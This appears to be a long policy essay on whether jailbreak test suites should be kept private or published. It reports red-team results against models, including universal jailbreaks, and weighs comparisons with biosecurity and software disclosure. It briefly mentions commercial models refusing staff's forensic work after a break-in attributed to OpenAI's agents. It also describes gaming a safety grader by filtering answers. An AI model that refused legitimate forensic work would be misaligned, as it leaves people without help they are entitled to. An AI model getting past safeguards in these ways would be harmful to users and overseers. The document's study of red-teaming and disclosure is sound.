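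A benchmark earns many of its longevity points for secrecy, so the high scores of the two private tests can't show that secrecy works. McGregor and colleagues also looked at how quickly models improved on seven of the benchmarks. Progress was slowest on the private ARC-AGI test, but they said seven was far too few to draw conclusions from. The team had a stake in the result, because at least one member helped create AILuminate. Several members later worked on the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, whose paper cites the longevity scores as a reason for withholding its own material. The study shows that few benchmark makers protect their tests, but not how long a public refusal-bypass test remains useful.

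Training on the test is also less of a problem for refusals than for mathematics. A model that has learned to refuse a published attack does resist that attack, whereas a student who memorizes exam answers has learned no mathematics. But the model may not resist other attacks. Three of the eight models that Maple and colleagues tested gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests. These models may have learned to recognize what a jailbreak looks like without getting better at spotting the harmful request inside it. Maple and colleagues also suggest that the models may have been robust, that they may have misunderstood the altered prompts, or that there may have been grading errors.

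A tester can deal with this by publishing only part of a test. AILuminate has more than 24,000 prompts in each language, split between a public practice set and a private official one. The grader needs protection too. McGregor and colleagues point out that a developer with AILuminate's grader could run it on every answer before the user saw it, block whatever it marked unsafe and get a perfect score.

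This is a convincing argument for keeping a set of prompts and a grader private, but it applies just as well to a test of whether chatbots write insults. It doesn't justify special limits on tests about weapons, or background checks, because any organization able to keep a file secret could run the private half. Secrecy can also make a benchmark less useful for research, as McGregor and colleagues accept, because other scientists can't repeat the work or see which questions a model got wrong.

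### Grading a weapons answer takes dangerous knowledge

The fourth argument applies more narrowly to the most dangerous topics. To tell whether a jailbroken model gave real help with a weapon, a grader has to know what a correct answer looks like. That requires an expert or a reference answer written by one, and the reference answer is itself hazardous, so only places that can protect such material should do the grading.

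The expert's comments on a model's answer may be even more dangerous than the answer. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, compare a harmful project to a puzzle in which the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous to publish. They add that this piece may be practical know-how that scientists seldom write down. A model may give a plausible procedure that would fail at one step. An expert who notes which step is wrong, and why, supplies the missing piece alongside the rest of the procedure.

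A tester can avoid much of this with simpler measurements. Anyone can see whether a model declined a request, and a grader who knows no chemistry can use Maple and colleagues' rules to mark an answer as unsafe because it treats the act as acceptable. Such counts give a rough upper limit on how many answers were actually dangerous.

But the limit may be far too high, as the 93-point gap between two of Nguyen and colleagues' graders showed. Even the stricter grader judged how convincing an answer was, not whether it would work in a laboratory. Maple and colleagues found that their automated graders tended to mark safe answers as unsafe, and the error rate was still above their target when they published. An open test can therefore show that a model almost never engages with weapons requests. If it often does, an expert has to find out whether its answers would help anyone.

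For chemical and biological tests, this is the strongest of the five arguments because it is specific about what needs protection: reference answers, expert comments and detailed outputs. The seed prompts and the rules for recognizing a refusal often don't need to be confined. The argument is weaker for cyberattacks, because testers can often run a model's code on an isolated machine to see whether it works, so they have less need for a written answer key. In child safety, recognizing a harmful answer takes less technical knowledge, and the main obstacle is that the output may be illegal.

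### Institutions can keep records and answer for mistakes

The last argument is about accountability. Anyone with access to a dangerous suite could misuse or leak it. An institution can vet its staff, record who opens each file and discipline people who break the rules, and a regulator or court can penalize an institution that fails to do so. None of this is possible with an anonymous person who downloads a file, so the people who hold dangerous suites should work within institutions.

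Maple and colleagues say MLCommons, for example, keeps such records, including the test settings, the times of the tests, the models' answers, the human graders' notes and the scores, and makes them available to authorized auditors and researchers. They argue that an outside check should rest on this evidence and not just on a developer's word. However, in the only completed review they describe, a member organization examined the attack code. That is better than no review, but a reviewer from the same consortium has limited independence.

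Records are useful only if someone independent can read them and act on what they find. McGregor and colleagues plan to let benchmark makers score themselves, without asking for evidence that they took the precautions they claim. A system for confining dangerous tests would need to be stricter. Bostrom cautions that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and that outsiders have reason to be skeptical when insiders insist on secrecy. The risk of self-serving secrecy is obvious when a developer tests its own model and would lose money by publishing a bad result.

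The person also may not need to work for an institution. An independent researcher could pass a background check, sign an agreement and do all her work on a supervised system that records every file she opens, while a university laboratory might do none of these things. The argument supports a set of conditions that many institutions and some individuals could meet. Logs won't stop a determined insider from memorizing an attack, but they narrow the list of suspects after a leak.

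### The comparison with dangerous biology

Supporters of confinement often point to biology, where society already restricts who may handle the most dangerous organisms. Under the US select agent rules, a laboratory must register with the federal government before it can keep any pathogen or toxin on an official list. Anyone who handles them must pass a federal security check. The laboratory must also keep an inventory, get approval before transferring samples, and report any theft, loss or release.

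Biosafety levels cover how people work with microbes. Level 1 is ordinary bench work with microbes that rarely make healthy people ill. Each higher level has stricter requirements for practices, equipment and buildings. At level 4, the highest, staff work in sealed facilities and use either full protective suits or enclosed cabinets.

These rules mainly cover materials, buildings and people. Lewis and colleagues complain that biosecurity still concentrates on physical materials, although information is increasingly the greater concern. A test suite is almost entirely information, so the 2011–12 dispute over whether to publish two bird flu studies is a closer comparison.

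The H5N1 strain had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in the United States and Japan each altered it so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists commonly use to study human flu. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, and US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review them.

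In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that neither journal publish its paper in full, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. The board wanted the journals to remove the details others would need to repeat the experiments. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* reports that certain authorized researchers would still get everything. MLCommons now does something very similar with its attacks. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* calls the request unprecedented in scientific research.

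The board reversed itself in March 2012, after the scientists had revised both papers (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). It voted unanimously to recommend full publication of one and 12 to 6 for the other. The board had no legal power over the journals, and the United States had no general policy on this kind of research. The researchers themselves agreed to pause similar experiments for 60 days, and the pause lasted about a year.

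Part of the problem was that the board gave its advice months after Fouchier had described his result at a conference in September 2011. Lewis and colleagues observe that malicious people can also learn from a public argument over whether to release something which information experts consider dangerous. Later US policy moved the decision earlier, to when the government decides whether to fund an experiment. Someone planning a hazardous test suite could likewise decide who will hold the reference answers before anybody writes them.

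Epstein considers it especially important that the government's 2013 policy allowed scientists to create a more transmissible virus only if the same virus could plausibly arise naturally. Otherwise, he argues, the research might create a danger that would never have existed. Under a similar rule, testers would write only attacks and answers that an attacker was likely to come up with. MLCommons already follows something like this rule, since it uses known attacks and doesn't invent new ones. The drawback is that its benchmark can't measure how well a model would withstand a new attack.

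Another rule in the 2013 policy weakens the biological precedent. Officials could fund the research only if they expected the researchers to share their findings broadly to benefit global health. The government confined the virus but expected the findings to circulate, so the policy is not a precedent for confining text.

Biologists have sometimes withheld information voluntarily. In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralize. Because there was no known treatment, they got permission to publish without depositing the toxin's genetic sequence in a public database, which left few other groups able to work on a treatment. Lewis and colleagues report that when other laboratories finally received samples of the organism, their results contradicted the original claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins. A confined jailbreak test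 could also produce a false alarm or false reassurance, and outsiders would have no way to catch it.

The comparison with pathogens fails most clearly on copying. A scientist who wants more of a virus has to grow it, keep it alive and store it safely, and a laboratory that loses a vial may notice the gap in its inventory. Anyone can copy a prompt in a second, and nothing goes missing. Preventing the first leak is therefore more important than with a pathogen, but also less likely to succeed. Even the US government's leading biological laboratories reported serious safety lapses in 2014, and their materials were much harder to copy.

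A pathogen can also infect someone by accident and a stored prompt cannot, so most of the precautions in biosafety levels 1 to 4 would not help protect a file of jailbreaks. If a biological test suite leaks, controls on materials still make misuse harder, although Lewis and colleagues warn that making organisms from published genetic sequences is becoming easier. Using a stolen exploit requires no controlled materials, so a leak from a cyber test suite could cause damage within hours.

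## The case for letting outsiders run them

Restricting these tests to insiders means fewer people look for flaws, so some will go unfixed until a criminal finds them. Advocates of outside testing also doubt whether companies grade themselves honestly, and they worry about who would get approval under a closed system.

"Outsider" can mean a government institute testing under an agreement with the developer, or a stranger with an ordinary account. Most of the evidence that outsiders find flaws comes from institutes, nonprofits and bounty programs. Publishing a test suite mainly helps strangers, so this evidence does not necessarily support publishing one.

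### Many testers or a few skilled ones

Anthropic published the largest of the recent efforts in January 2026. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes filters meant to stop universal jailbreaks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Testers spent about 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts on the final version, which guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. To count as universal, a jailbreak had to get the model to answer all eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Nobody found one, but the most successful attack, which took 30 hours to find, met that standard on six or seven of the eight.

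Three months later the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including tasks the model carries out over many steps, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI had described the model's safeguards as its strongest to date.

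FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, automated the search for jailbreaks. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it reported sending several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models, using attacks assembled from known parts. It found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the models and none in the other two.

| | Anthropic's program | AI Security Institute | FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
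| Model | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Harm tested | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Cyberattacks | Those weapons, explosives and cyberattacks |
| Effort | About 1,736 hours | Six hours | Several hundred thousand automated prompts |
| Standard for a universal jailbreak | All eight questions, at half the detail or better | Worked on every request OpenAI had flagged | More than three quarters of the requests in one type of harm |
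| Found | None | One | None in Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, hundreds across Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro |

The institute's six hours of expert testing can't be compared directly with the 1,736 hours in Anthropic's program, because the testers attacked different models, over different harms, with different standards of success. The institute had also developed a stronger method of attack in February, after Anthropic's program ended. Its testers also drew on long experience. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies said his team at the institute had spent two years on such work with most of the leading developers. The comparison is also not between insiders and outsiders, since Anthropic ran its testing with the bounty company HackerOne.

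A footnote in Anthropic's own paper is better evidence about the effect of testers' skill. Bounty participants made 569,000 attempts on an earlier version of the filters without finding a universal jailbreak. Experts working outside the bounty program did find universal jailbreaks for the same version, though Cunningham and colleagues say it took substantial effort and automated tools. FAR.AI also found that, for some models, expert guidance raised the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

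There is also some evidence that having many testers helps. Anthropic held a public challenge in 2025 in which 339 people made over 300,000 attempts. Four of them got through all eight levels, according to *Constitutional Classifiers*, and Anthropic judged that only one had found a true universal jailbreak. If the company had invited ten of the 339 at random, it would have had about a 3% chance of including that person. It would have chosen more carefully than that, but an open contest can find talented people whom nobody would have thought to invite.

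One skilled team isn't enough either. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, according to its technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). OpenAI had updated the safeguards since the institute's test, so both results may be right. FAR.AI also found none in Claude Fable 5, but *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the institute had developed a jailbreak for that model within hours. OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips, about 80 years on a single chip, to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that someone still found one that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

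The number of testers a model needs seems to depend on how well its developer has defended it. Several skilled teams working separately look more useful than a crowd for testing the strongest models, while almost anyone can test the weakest. FAR.AI estimated that an attacker with its tools could break Grok 4.5 across every type of harm for $58, compared with more than $14,000 for either of the two models that withstood its attacks. Some of the attacks used parts that anyone could find online in about fifteen minutes. Grok 4.5 was not consistently better defended than its predecessor. The number of universal jailbreaks for biology fell from ten to none, but the other four categories had as many as before or more.

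FAR.AI says known defences exist for every weakness it found. If so, the developers of the vulnerable models lacked the motivation to fix them, and more testers would help mainly by embarrassing those developers. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini, because jailbreaks differ in severity. That's a reasonable objection to a ranking by price, but it doesn't explain why FAR.AI found nothing in two competitors' models using the same tools.

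### Developers who grade themselves

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have reason to understate failures. Companies like to advertise that their models withstood outside attack, and a confirmed universal jailbreak undermines that claim. Legal scholars have also warned that a written record of a risk could help someone suing the company for negligence. Developers usually score reports against criteria they don't publish, so a flaw that gets the highest rating at one company may get a very low one at another.

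Without a neutral grader, a dispute over how serious a jailbreak is can drag on, as one did in June 2026. Days after Claude Fable 5 was released, researchers at Amazon and several other companies reportedly jailbroke it. Anthropic called the problem a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said it had only verbal evidence of it. The US government, which said the report came from a highly credible partner, restricted access to the model. Weeks later, CNAS still described the severity as contested.

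Outsiders have interests too. A bounty hunter earns more for a severe flaw, and a nonprofit gets more attention for an alarming ranking. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and promotes its own minimum standard for safeguards. Developers also sometimes disclose bad news. Cunningham and colleagues reported that the experts had succeeded against the team's earlier filters, although Anthropic left this out of its shorter public account, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

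The developer's conflict of interest justifies having someone else assign the final grade. It doesn't matter much whether the grader is a public institute, a university or a panel, as long as the developer doesn't choose the grader or control what it publishes. Someone who downloads a test suite could also do the grading, but would usually lack the knowledge to judge answers about weapons.

### Results nobody else can check

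Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief, criticizes developers for advertising the results of internal attacks that neither governments nor independent researchers can repeat. To check the result of Anthropic's program, for example, an outsider would need the eight questions, the criteria for judging whether an answer had half the detail of the unguarded model's answer, and the unguarded model itself. The result might also have been different with another eight questions.

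Publishing all this would not be enough, because the product keeps changing. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after the institute reported its jailbreak. The Decoder reports that the institute, a government body with experts and the developer's cooperation, could not verify how well the final version worked. Anyone repeating a test needs the same model behind the same filters, which only the developer can preserve. Longpre and colleagues list lasting access to an unchanged model among the things researchers need.

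Most of the benefit of reproducing a test comes from having a second competent team repeat it and publish whether it got the same answer. That team must be independent, but there could be only a few such teams or many. Open publication adds the chance that somebody unexpected will spot a mistake, which is worth having in a test of insults or fraud, but in a biology test it could expose the reference answers.

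As a compromise, FAR.AI published its results, a taxonomy of jailbreaks, its method of estimating costs and abridged examples of successful attacks, but withheld some attacks. Readers can examine the reasoning, but they have to trust FAR.AI about anything that depends on what it left out.

### Small companies and open-weight models

A company may have good reasons to run an open-weight model on its own computers, even without the original developer's filters. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, commercial models refused to help its staff with the forensic work, so the staff used an open-weight model instead, according to *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, an analysis from disclose.io, which promotes protections for security researchers.

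Such a company can build a filter, and filters are getting cheaper. Anthropic says its new system adds only about 1% to the cost of running a large model. It is harder to find out whether a filter works. Cunningham and colleagues compared their filters on about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which testers had tried to extract weapons information. A firm with five engineers has no comparable data, and a government institute is unlikely to test its product before launch. If good test suites are available only to large developers, small ones will release models they haven't tested properly.

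A testing service could meet much of this need. The company would give the service access to its product, and the service would run the attacks and report which kinds succeeded, without sharing the attacks. Somebody would have to pay for the service, and the company would find it hard to fix a weakness without seeing the attacks that exposed it. That would be a real handicap in cyber tests, where an engineer may need to repeat an attack many times while adjusting a filter.

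The need is also smaller for weapons than it first appears, because a determined attacker can run the same open-weight model without the company's filter. The filter matters more in child safety, where an easy-to-use product may create new offenders. For most other harms, small companies could do much of the testing they need with public tests built from old attacks, since old attacks worked on two of the four leading models FAR.AI tested.

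### Who would get approved

Any approval system favours people with the resources to meet its requirements. A university has lawyers, secure rooms and an established name, while an independent researcher may have only a good record of finding flaws. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* points out that New York's RAISE Act exempts accredited universities doing AI research from duties it places on developers, but gives independent researchers no equivalent exemption. Another New York bill would require large developers to hire outside verifiers, whom the state would accredit from 2029. Neither measure governs who may test a model, as the analysis acknowledges, but lawmakers who later want a list of trusted testers may well start with the institutions already named in law.

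The problem is more serious internationally. During the dispute over Fable 5, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the model, and Anthropic responded by cutting off public access. CNAS says this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict an AI model. A similar order covering a test suite would leave most of the world relying on American assurances, and nationality limits on testers could have the same effect with less public notice.

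People outside the leading countries may also find different flaws. Longpre and colleagues' examples of discoveries by outsiders include weaknesses in languages with little training text. A team in London or San Francisco could hire speakers of those languages, but only if it thought to do so.

These are good reasons to broaden approval, with public criteria, help with costs and approved testers in more countries, but weaker reasons to abandon it. Free distribution would not make testing equal, since few people can match OpenAI's 700,000 chip hours. For the most dangerous biological material, fairness and safety conflict because each additional holder raises the chance of a leak. Giving several regions their own small, accountable group of testers would reduce that conflict but not remove it.

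### The safe harbor proposal

Many outsiders can write their own test suites, but the developer may ban or sue them for using them. Longpre and colleagues said in 2024 that they knew of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing work, which cost him hundreds of dollars in lost subscriptions.

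The 2024 paper "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" asks companies for two promises, one of which is a legal safe harbor: a promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow the company's disclosure policy. Its main legal concerns are two American laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue over unauthorized access to a computer, and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. Under the proposal, the company must not be the sole judge of good faith, a power that Meta and Anthropic reserved for themselves at the time.

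The technical safe harbor is a developer's promise not to penalize researchers' accounts. Applications for access would get a timely, independent review, appeals would follow an open process, and the developer would reinstate anyone it had wrongly suspended. If a university approved its own researchers, the developer could trace their activity through the university's access keys and hold the university responsible for misuse.

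Researchers would accept duties in return:

- They would test only the systems the policy covers.
- They would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or longer where releasing them would break the law.
- They would avoid disrupting services, harming users or invading anyone's privacy.
- If they came across other people's data, they would stop, report it and delete their copies.

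More than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea in March 2024, according to Stanford HAI.

A criminal could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues answer that the protection depends on what a person actually did, which a court could examine afterwards. This works well for lawsuits but less well for accounts, because the owner of a protected account may already have a usable answer about a pathogen by the time anyone reviews their conduct. Longpre and colleagues accept that telling researchers from criminals is difficult and suggest that an independent body could approve people in advance. For weapons tests, the technical safe harbor then becomes a form of gated access in which somebody other than the developer decides who gets access.

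The proposal is therefore narrower than some of its supporters suggest. It protects testing but does not require anyone to publish working attacks, so someone who wants to restrict access to biological reference answers could still sign the letter. Its 90-day norm needs an exception for jailbreaks that a developer cannot fix. Its promise also covers only civil claims, so a tester whose work produced illegal images could still be prosecuted.

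### What has happened since 2024

OpenAI responded to an early draft of the proposal by extending its existing safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Cohere, a smaller developer, allowed deliberate attacks on its system if researchers disclosed the results properly, but it made no explicit legal promises, according to a post by the proposal's authors for the Knight First Amendment Institute. In February 2025, Stanford HAI found that still no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

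In its 2024 review of exemptions to Section 1201, the US Copyright Office considered researchers' request to exempt tests of whether AI systems are trustworthy. The Justice Department wrote in support of specific protections. The government refused the exemption, partly because it thought researchers did not need one. The Office concluded that using jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a ban and getting around rate limits do not by themselves violate Section 1201. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, whose account comes from advocates who took part, treats this as partly good news.

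That gives researchers a useful argument in court but no immunity. A developer can still close their accounts or sue under another law. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors should decline to charge good-faith security research, but the policy expressly gives defendants no enforceable right. The Copyright Office has begun its next review, and comments on renewing the exemption for security research are due on September 28, 2026.

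Private companies have made more progress. In 2026, HackerOne introduced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard authorization that its customers can adopt to permit testing and promise researchers legal protection. MSSP Alert's *HackerOne Addresses the Thorny Issue of Security Testing AI Systems* reports that the company's earlier version for ordinary software became widely used. The AI version helps a researcher only if the developer of the model she wants to test has adopted it.

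State lawmakers have mostly not addressed researchers' legal risk. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* examines ten measures in seven states, including laws in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. None makes researchers liable or gives them a safe harbor. The paper infers that the laws could still hinder testing indirectly, because a developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has another reason to refuse an ambiguous request from an honest tester. But the laws concern disasters with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, far beyond an ordinary test. Connecticut's law comes closest to helping, because it defines a cyberattack as unauthorized access and so excludes a test that the system's owner has approved.

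### What computer security learned

Supporters of outside testing often point to computer security, where researchers and companies have argued for decades about publishing software flaws. The CERT Coordination Center in the United States began taking reports of flaws in 1988 and passing them to the companies that could fix them, but some companies took a very long time. In the 1990s many researchers turned to full disclosure, immediately publishing everything they knew on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, so that users could protect themselves and companies would be embarrassed into acting.

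The field gradually settled on coordinated disclosure, which lets the researcher publish after a deadline. The CERT center adopted a 45-day deadline in 2000, and 90-day deadlines later became common. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe coordinated disclosure as a hard-won compromise and want AI developers to adopt it.

The compromise depends on the threat that the details will come out even if the software company ignores the report. A responsible researcher can't make that threat with a jailbreak that gets accurate instructions for a pathogen, because publishing it could do more harm than the company's delay. She can still announce that the flaw exists, how severe an independent grader thinks it is and how many days it has been open. That puts pressure on the company without helping attackers much, although it may tell them which model to try.

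Fixes to AI models are also less reliable than software patches, which usually close a particular hole. CNAS argues that some way around a model's refusals will always remain, because no model generalizes perfectly from its training.

Public attack tools are a second precedent. H. D. Moore released Metasploit in 2003 as a free collection of working exploits, and the security company Rapid7 bought it in 2009. Security staff use it to check whether their own networks can be broken into, but criminals use it too. Its popularity among professionals shows that defenders find it valuable, but it doesn't show that the tool has prevented more break-ins than it has assisted.

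Metasploit is a fair comparison for a public suite of old jailbreaks. Most of its exploits target known flaws, many of which have patches that the tester can usually install. A company with an open-weight model can similarly add or improve a filter, but someone testing a closed model can only ask the developer to fix it. The comparison doesn't cover reference answers for chemical or biological weapons, because those would stay dangerous even after every model was fixed, while nothing in Metasploit would once every computer owner had updated their software.

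Governments have also tried restricting such tools. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement between countries to coordinate export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. In December 2013 its 41 members extended these controls to systems for creating, operating or delivering "intrusion software", and to the technology for developing it. They wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments.

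The wording also affected defenders. A researcher who explains a flaw to a foreign software company may have to describe how to exploit it, and that explanation could count as controlled technology. When the US Commerce Department proposed rules to apply the controls in May 2015, it received more than 260 comments, most of them critical. That autumn, Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal complications. Because the controls exempted material in the public domain, a researcher might need a licence to warn one foreign company privately but not to publish the same details.

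The Commerce Department dropped its proposal, and the United States went back to negotiate. In December 2017 the members exempted technology shared to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents, but kept the controls on intrusion tools. The US version took effect in March 2022, with a broad licence exception for legitimate security work and tighter limits for certain governments and users.

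The episode shows that the first draft obstructed defenders for years because its drafters described a technology without asking who had to exchange it to fix flaws. Opponents of confinement cite it as proof that controls on attack tools backfire, which is a broader claim than it supports. A rule confining jailbreak suites could make the same mistake by forbidding a tester in Nairobi to send a working attack to a developer in California. Such a rule should include the exemption for reporting flaws across borders from the beginning, and it should never make publishing an attack legally easier than reporting it privately.

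## Deciding what to publish, part by part

A test suite has six parts, from seed prompts to recorded outputs, and its publisher can give one part to everybody while keeping another on a single locked machine. People who argue about whether a suite should be "open" or "closed" treat these different parts as one, much as the first Wassenaar controls treated different things as one. The publisher also has to decide how much detail to give about the results.

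### What existing suites release

HarmBench and JailbreakBench are among the most open benchmarks. According to Maple and colleagues, the most widely used jailbreak benchmarks publish both their prompts and their graders, and JailbreakBench requires the same openness from people who submit results. This makes a test easy for other laboratories to repeat, but just as easy for developers to train on.

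SORRY-Bench, another test of refusals, restricts access to its dataset and numbers its versions. The numbering ties each score to a known set of prompts and lets the makers replace prompts that have become too familiar. Maple and colleagues object that this approach addresses contamination but doesn't weigh the release against possible misuse.

A third approach is to remove the dangerous material before publishing. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) evaluates capability with multiple-choice questions, including 1,273 on biology and the 408 on chemistry that Amazon used. Krishna and colleagues report that its makers filtered out sensitive information first, so the questions test knowledge related to weapons without supplying the most hazardous details. Publication still limited reuse of the questions, because the outside firm that questioned Amazon's model excluded any that appeared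 word for word in WMDP, to avoid leakage. Filtering should also work well for the seed prompts of a refusal-bypass test, because a request can be plainly malicious without containing any technical detail.

The data company Scale AI has combined filtering with an application form. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had people attack defended models over several messages. The attackers succeeded on more than 70% of HarmBench's requests, while the reported success rates for automated single-message attacks on the same defences were in the single digits. The team collected 2,912 prompts from 537 of these jailbreaks. Before release, it removed the full set of model answers and any jailbreak that might contain sensitive information, checked the rest against US export controls with lawyers, and notified the defences' developers. Researchers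 now apply for the prompts through Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.

Li and colleagues judged the marginal risk low because many other collections of handwritten jailbreaks were already circulating. This reasoning holds only if the other collections worked about as well, which is uncertain because these jailbreaks had just beaten defences that stopped automated attacks.

For its later *Fortress* benchmark, Scale AI instead divided the prompts, publishing 500 and keeping others private to prevent contamination. Experts wrote more than 1,010 prompts about weapons, political violence and crime. Each malicious prompt has a harmless counterpart, so the test also identifies models that refuse too much.

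### Open tools with closed prompts

If a tool is "open source", its code is public, but the harmful prompts may not be. The popular tool Promptfoo has remained open source since joining OpenAI in March 2026, according to the software company Apidog. OpenAI's *Red teaming* directs developers to the free tool and offers large customers a managed service.

Promptfoo's *Red Team Plugins* lists 157 plugins, each of which produces tests for one kind of failure. In the free edition, users download the code, but the plugins for chemical and biological weapons, cybercrime and child exploitation call a model on Promptfoo's servers to write the harmful requests. Promptfoo says users cannot generate these tests with their own models. Its *Data Handling and Privacy* page says the company tracks consent for the harmful plugins and collects the user's email address when its servers generate tests.

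This arrangement lets Promptfoo see who is asking for tests and stop serving those users. Users can still copy the prompts, because the tool always questions the target model from the user's side and so has to send them the prompts first. The arrangement also doesn't separate dangerous tests from harmless ones. The plugins for insults, profanity and praise of a competitor need the server, but the plugins for malicious code, romantic or sexual role-play involving minors, and HarmBench's prompts do not. Business customers can run every plugin inside their own network with no outside connection. Promptfoo probably uses the servers for technical and commercial reasons, since ordinary models often refuse to write harmful requests.

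Testing through someone else's server also reduces privacy. Unless users supply their own account with a model provider, Promptfoo's servers receive the prompt and the model's answer for grading. A company testing its model on biology could therefore send a hazardous answer to a third party, and a competitor of OpenAI could send OpenAI a record of an unreleased model's failures.

Two other open tools, garak from NVIDIA and PyRIT from Microsoft, run on the user's own computers. Red Hat's *Chapter 5. Test model safety with automated risk assessment* explains how to use garak on machines disconnected from the internet. This is useful to a hospital with a confidential product, but nobody else can see what a user is testing or cut off their access. Anyone adding weapons or child-exploitation prompts to such a tool should first find out whether the prompts will be included in the download and,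 if so, treat them as published.

### How the MLCommons benchmark works

The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0 is the most detailed example of a publisher deciding part by part what to publish. For the draft version 0.5, MLCommons measured ordinary behaviour on text with 1,200 public prompts. It left the models' names out of those results under its policy for unfinished benchmarks, but version 1.0 names the models. Version 0.7 was a method for classifying attacks, and with it MLCommons (2026) invited outsiders to contribute attacks for later releases.

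Maple and colleagues chose models by popularity, ranking open-weight chat models by a month of downloads from Hugging Face and taking at most one per company in each of two size classes. They lost two of the ten when the hosting service changed its catalogue, which left three small models and five large ones. They excluded closed models partly because the companies running them could have kept the prompts, and partly because terms of service may forbid such tests.

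The seed prompts came from about 12,000 public practice prompts in MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark. The team sent these to 12 models and kept the ones that at least two models answered unsafely. Among those, it preferred prompts that most models had handled safely, so that an attack would have a refusal to overcome and the prompt was already known to be able to draw out harmful content. Two people then picked 24 prompts for each of 11 types of harm, 264 in all. Because the team selected prompts this way, the results don't estimate how often models fail on weapons questions in general.

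The team sent every model each prompt in its plain form and again after applying attacks, always in a single message. It used twelve attacks but left one out of the results because the automated grader couldn't handle it. The grader scored each answer from 0 to 2 on two scales, one for whether it treated the harmful act as acceptable and one for whether it gave practical help. For most types of harm, an answer that scored 2 on either scale counted as unsafe.

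The main measure is the resilience gap:

resilience gap = share of safe answers to plain prompts − share of safe answers to attacked prompts

Across all eight models, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, an increase of 7.57 percentage points.

The three small models in that average had a mean gap of about 21 points, which implies that the five large ones averaged roughly zero. Results also varied by type of harm. Unsafe answers about violent crime rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, while those involving sexual content fell from 20.31% to 17.67%. Maple and colleagues suggest that attacks have the most room to increase unsafe answers where models refuse most reliably to begin with.

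The gap alone can mislead, because a model that gives unsafe answers to 20% of both plain and attacked prompts has a gap of zero. Readers need both rates. The drop from the 19.8-point gap for text reported in version 0.5 doesn't show progress in safety, because the team changed the models, prompts, attacks and grader between versions.

### Why 24 prompts are too few

A buyer would probably most like to know how each model did on each type of harm, but the benchmark has only 24 prompts per type, which is too few to measure this.

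If a model gives unsafe answers to three of 24 prompts, or 12.5%, the Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives a 95% range of about 4% to 31% for its true failure rate on prompts of that kind. A second model with no failures in 24 could still have a true rate of up to about 14%, so a table ranking it above the first might be wrong. If the first model had failed on 30 of 240 prompts, also 12.5%, the range would narrow to about 9% to 17%.

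The real numbers are just as small. Eight models each answered 24 plain weapons prompts, for a total of 192 answers. The published rate of 3.65% therefore corresponds to seven unsafe answers, an average of less than one per model.

Adding attacks helps less than adding prompts, because answers to different versions of the same request tend to resemble each other. Statisticians adjust for this by estimating how many independent answers the sample is worth:

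effective number of answers = total answers ÷ (1 + (attacks per prompt − 1) × correlation)

The correlation measures how alike the answers to one prompt are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 24 prompts, ten attacks and a hypothetical correlation of 0.3, the 240 answers give about as much information as 240 ÷ 3.7, or about 65, independent ones. Adding more attacks on the same 24 prompts could never raise that number above 24 ÷ 0.3 = 80.

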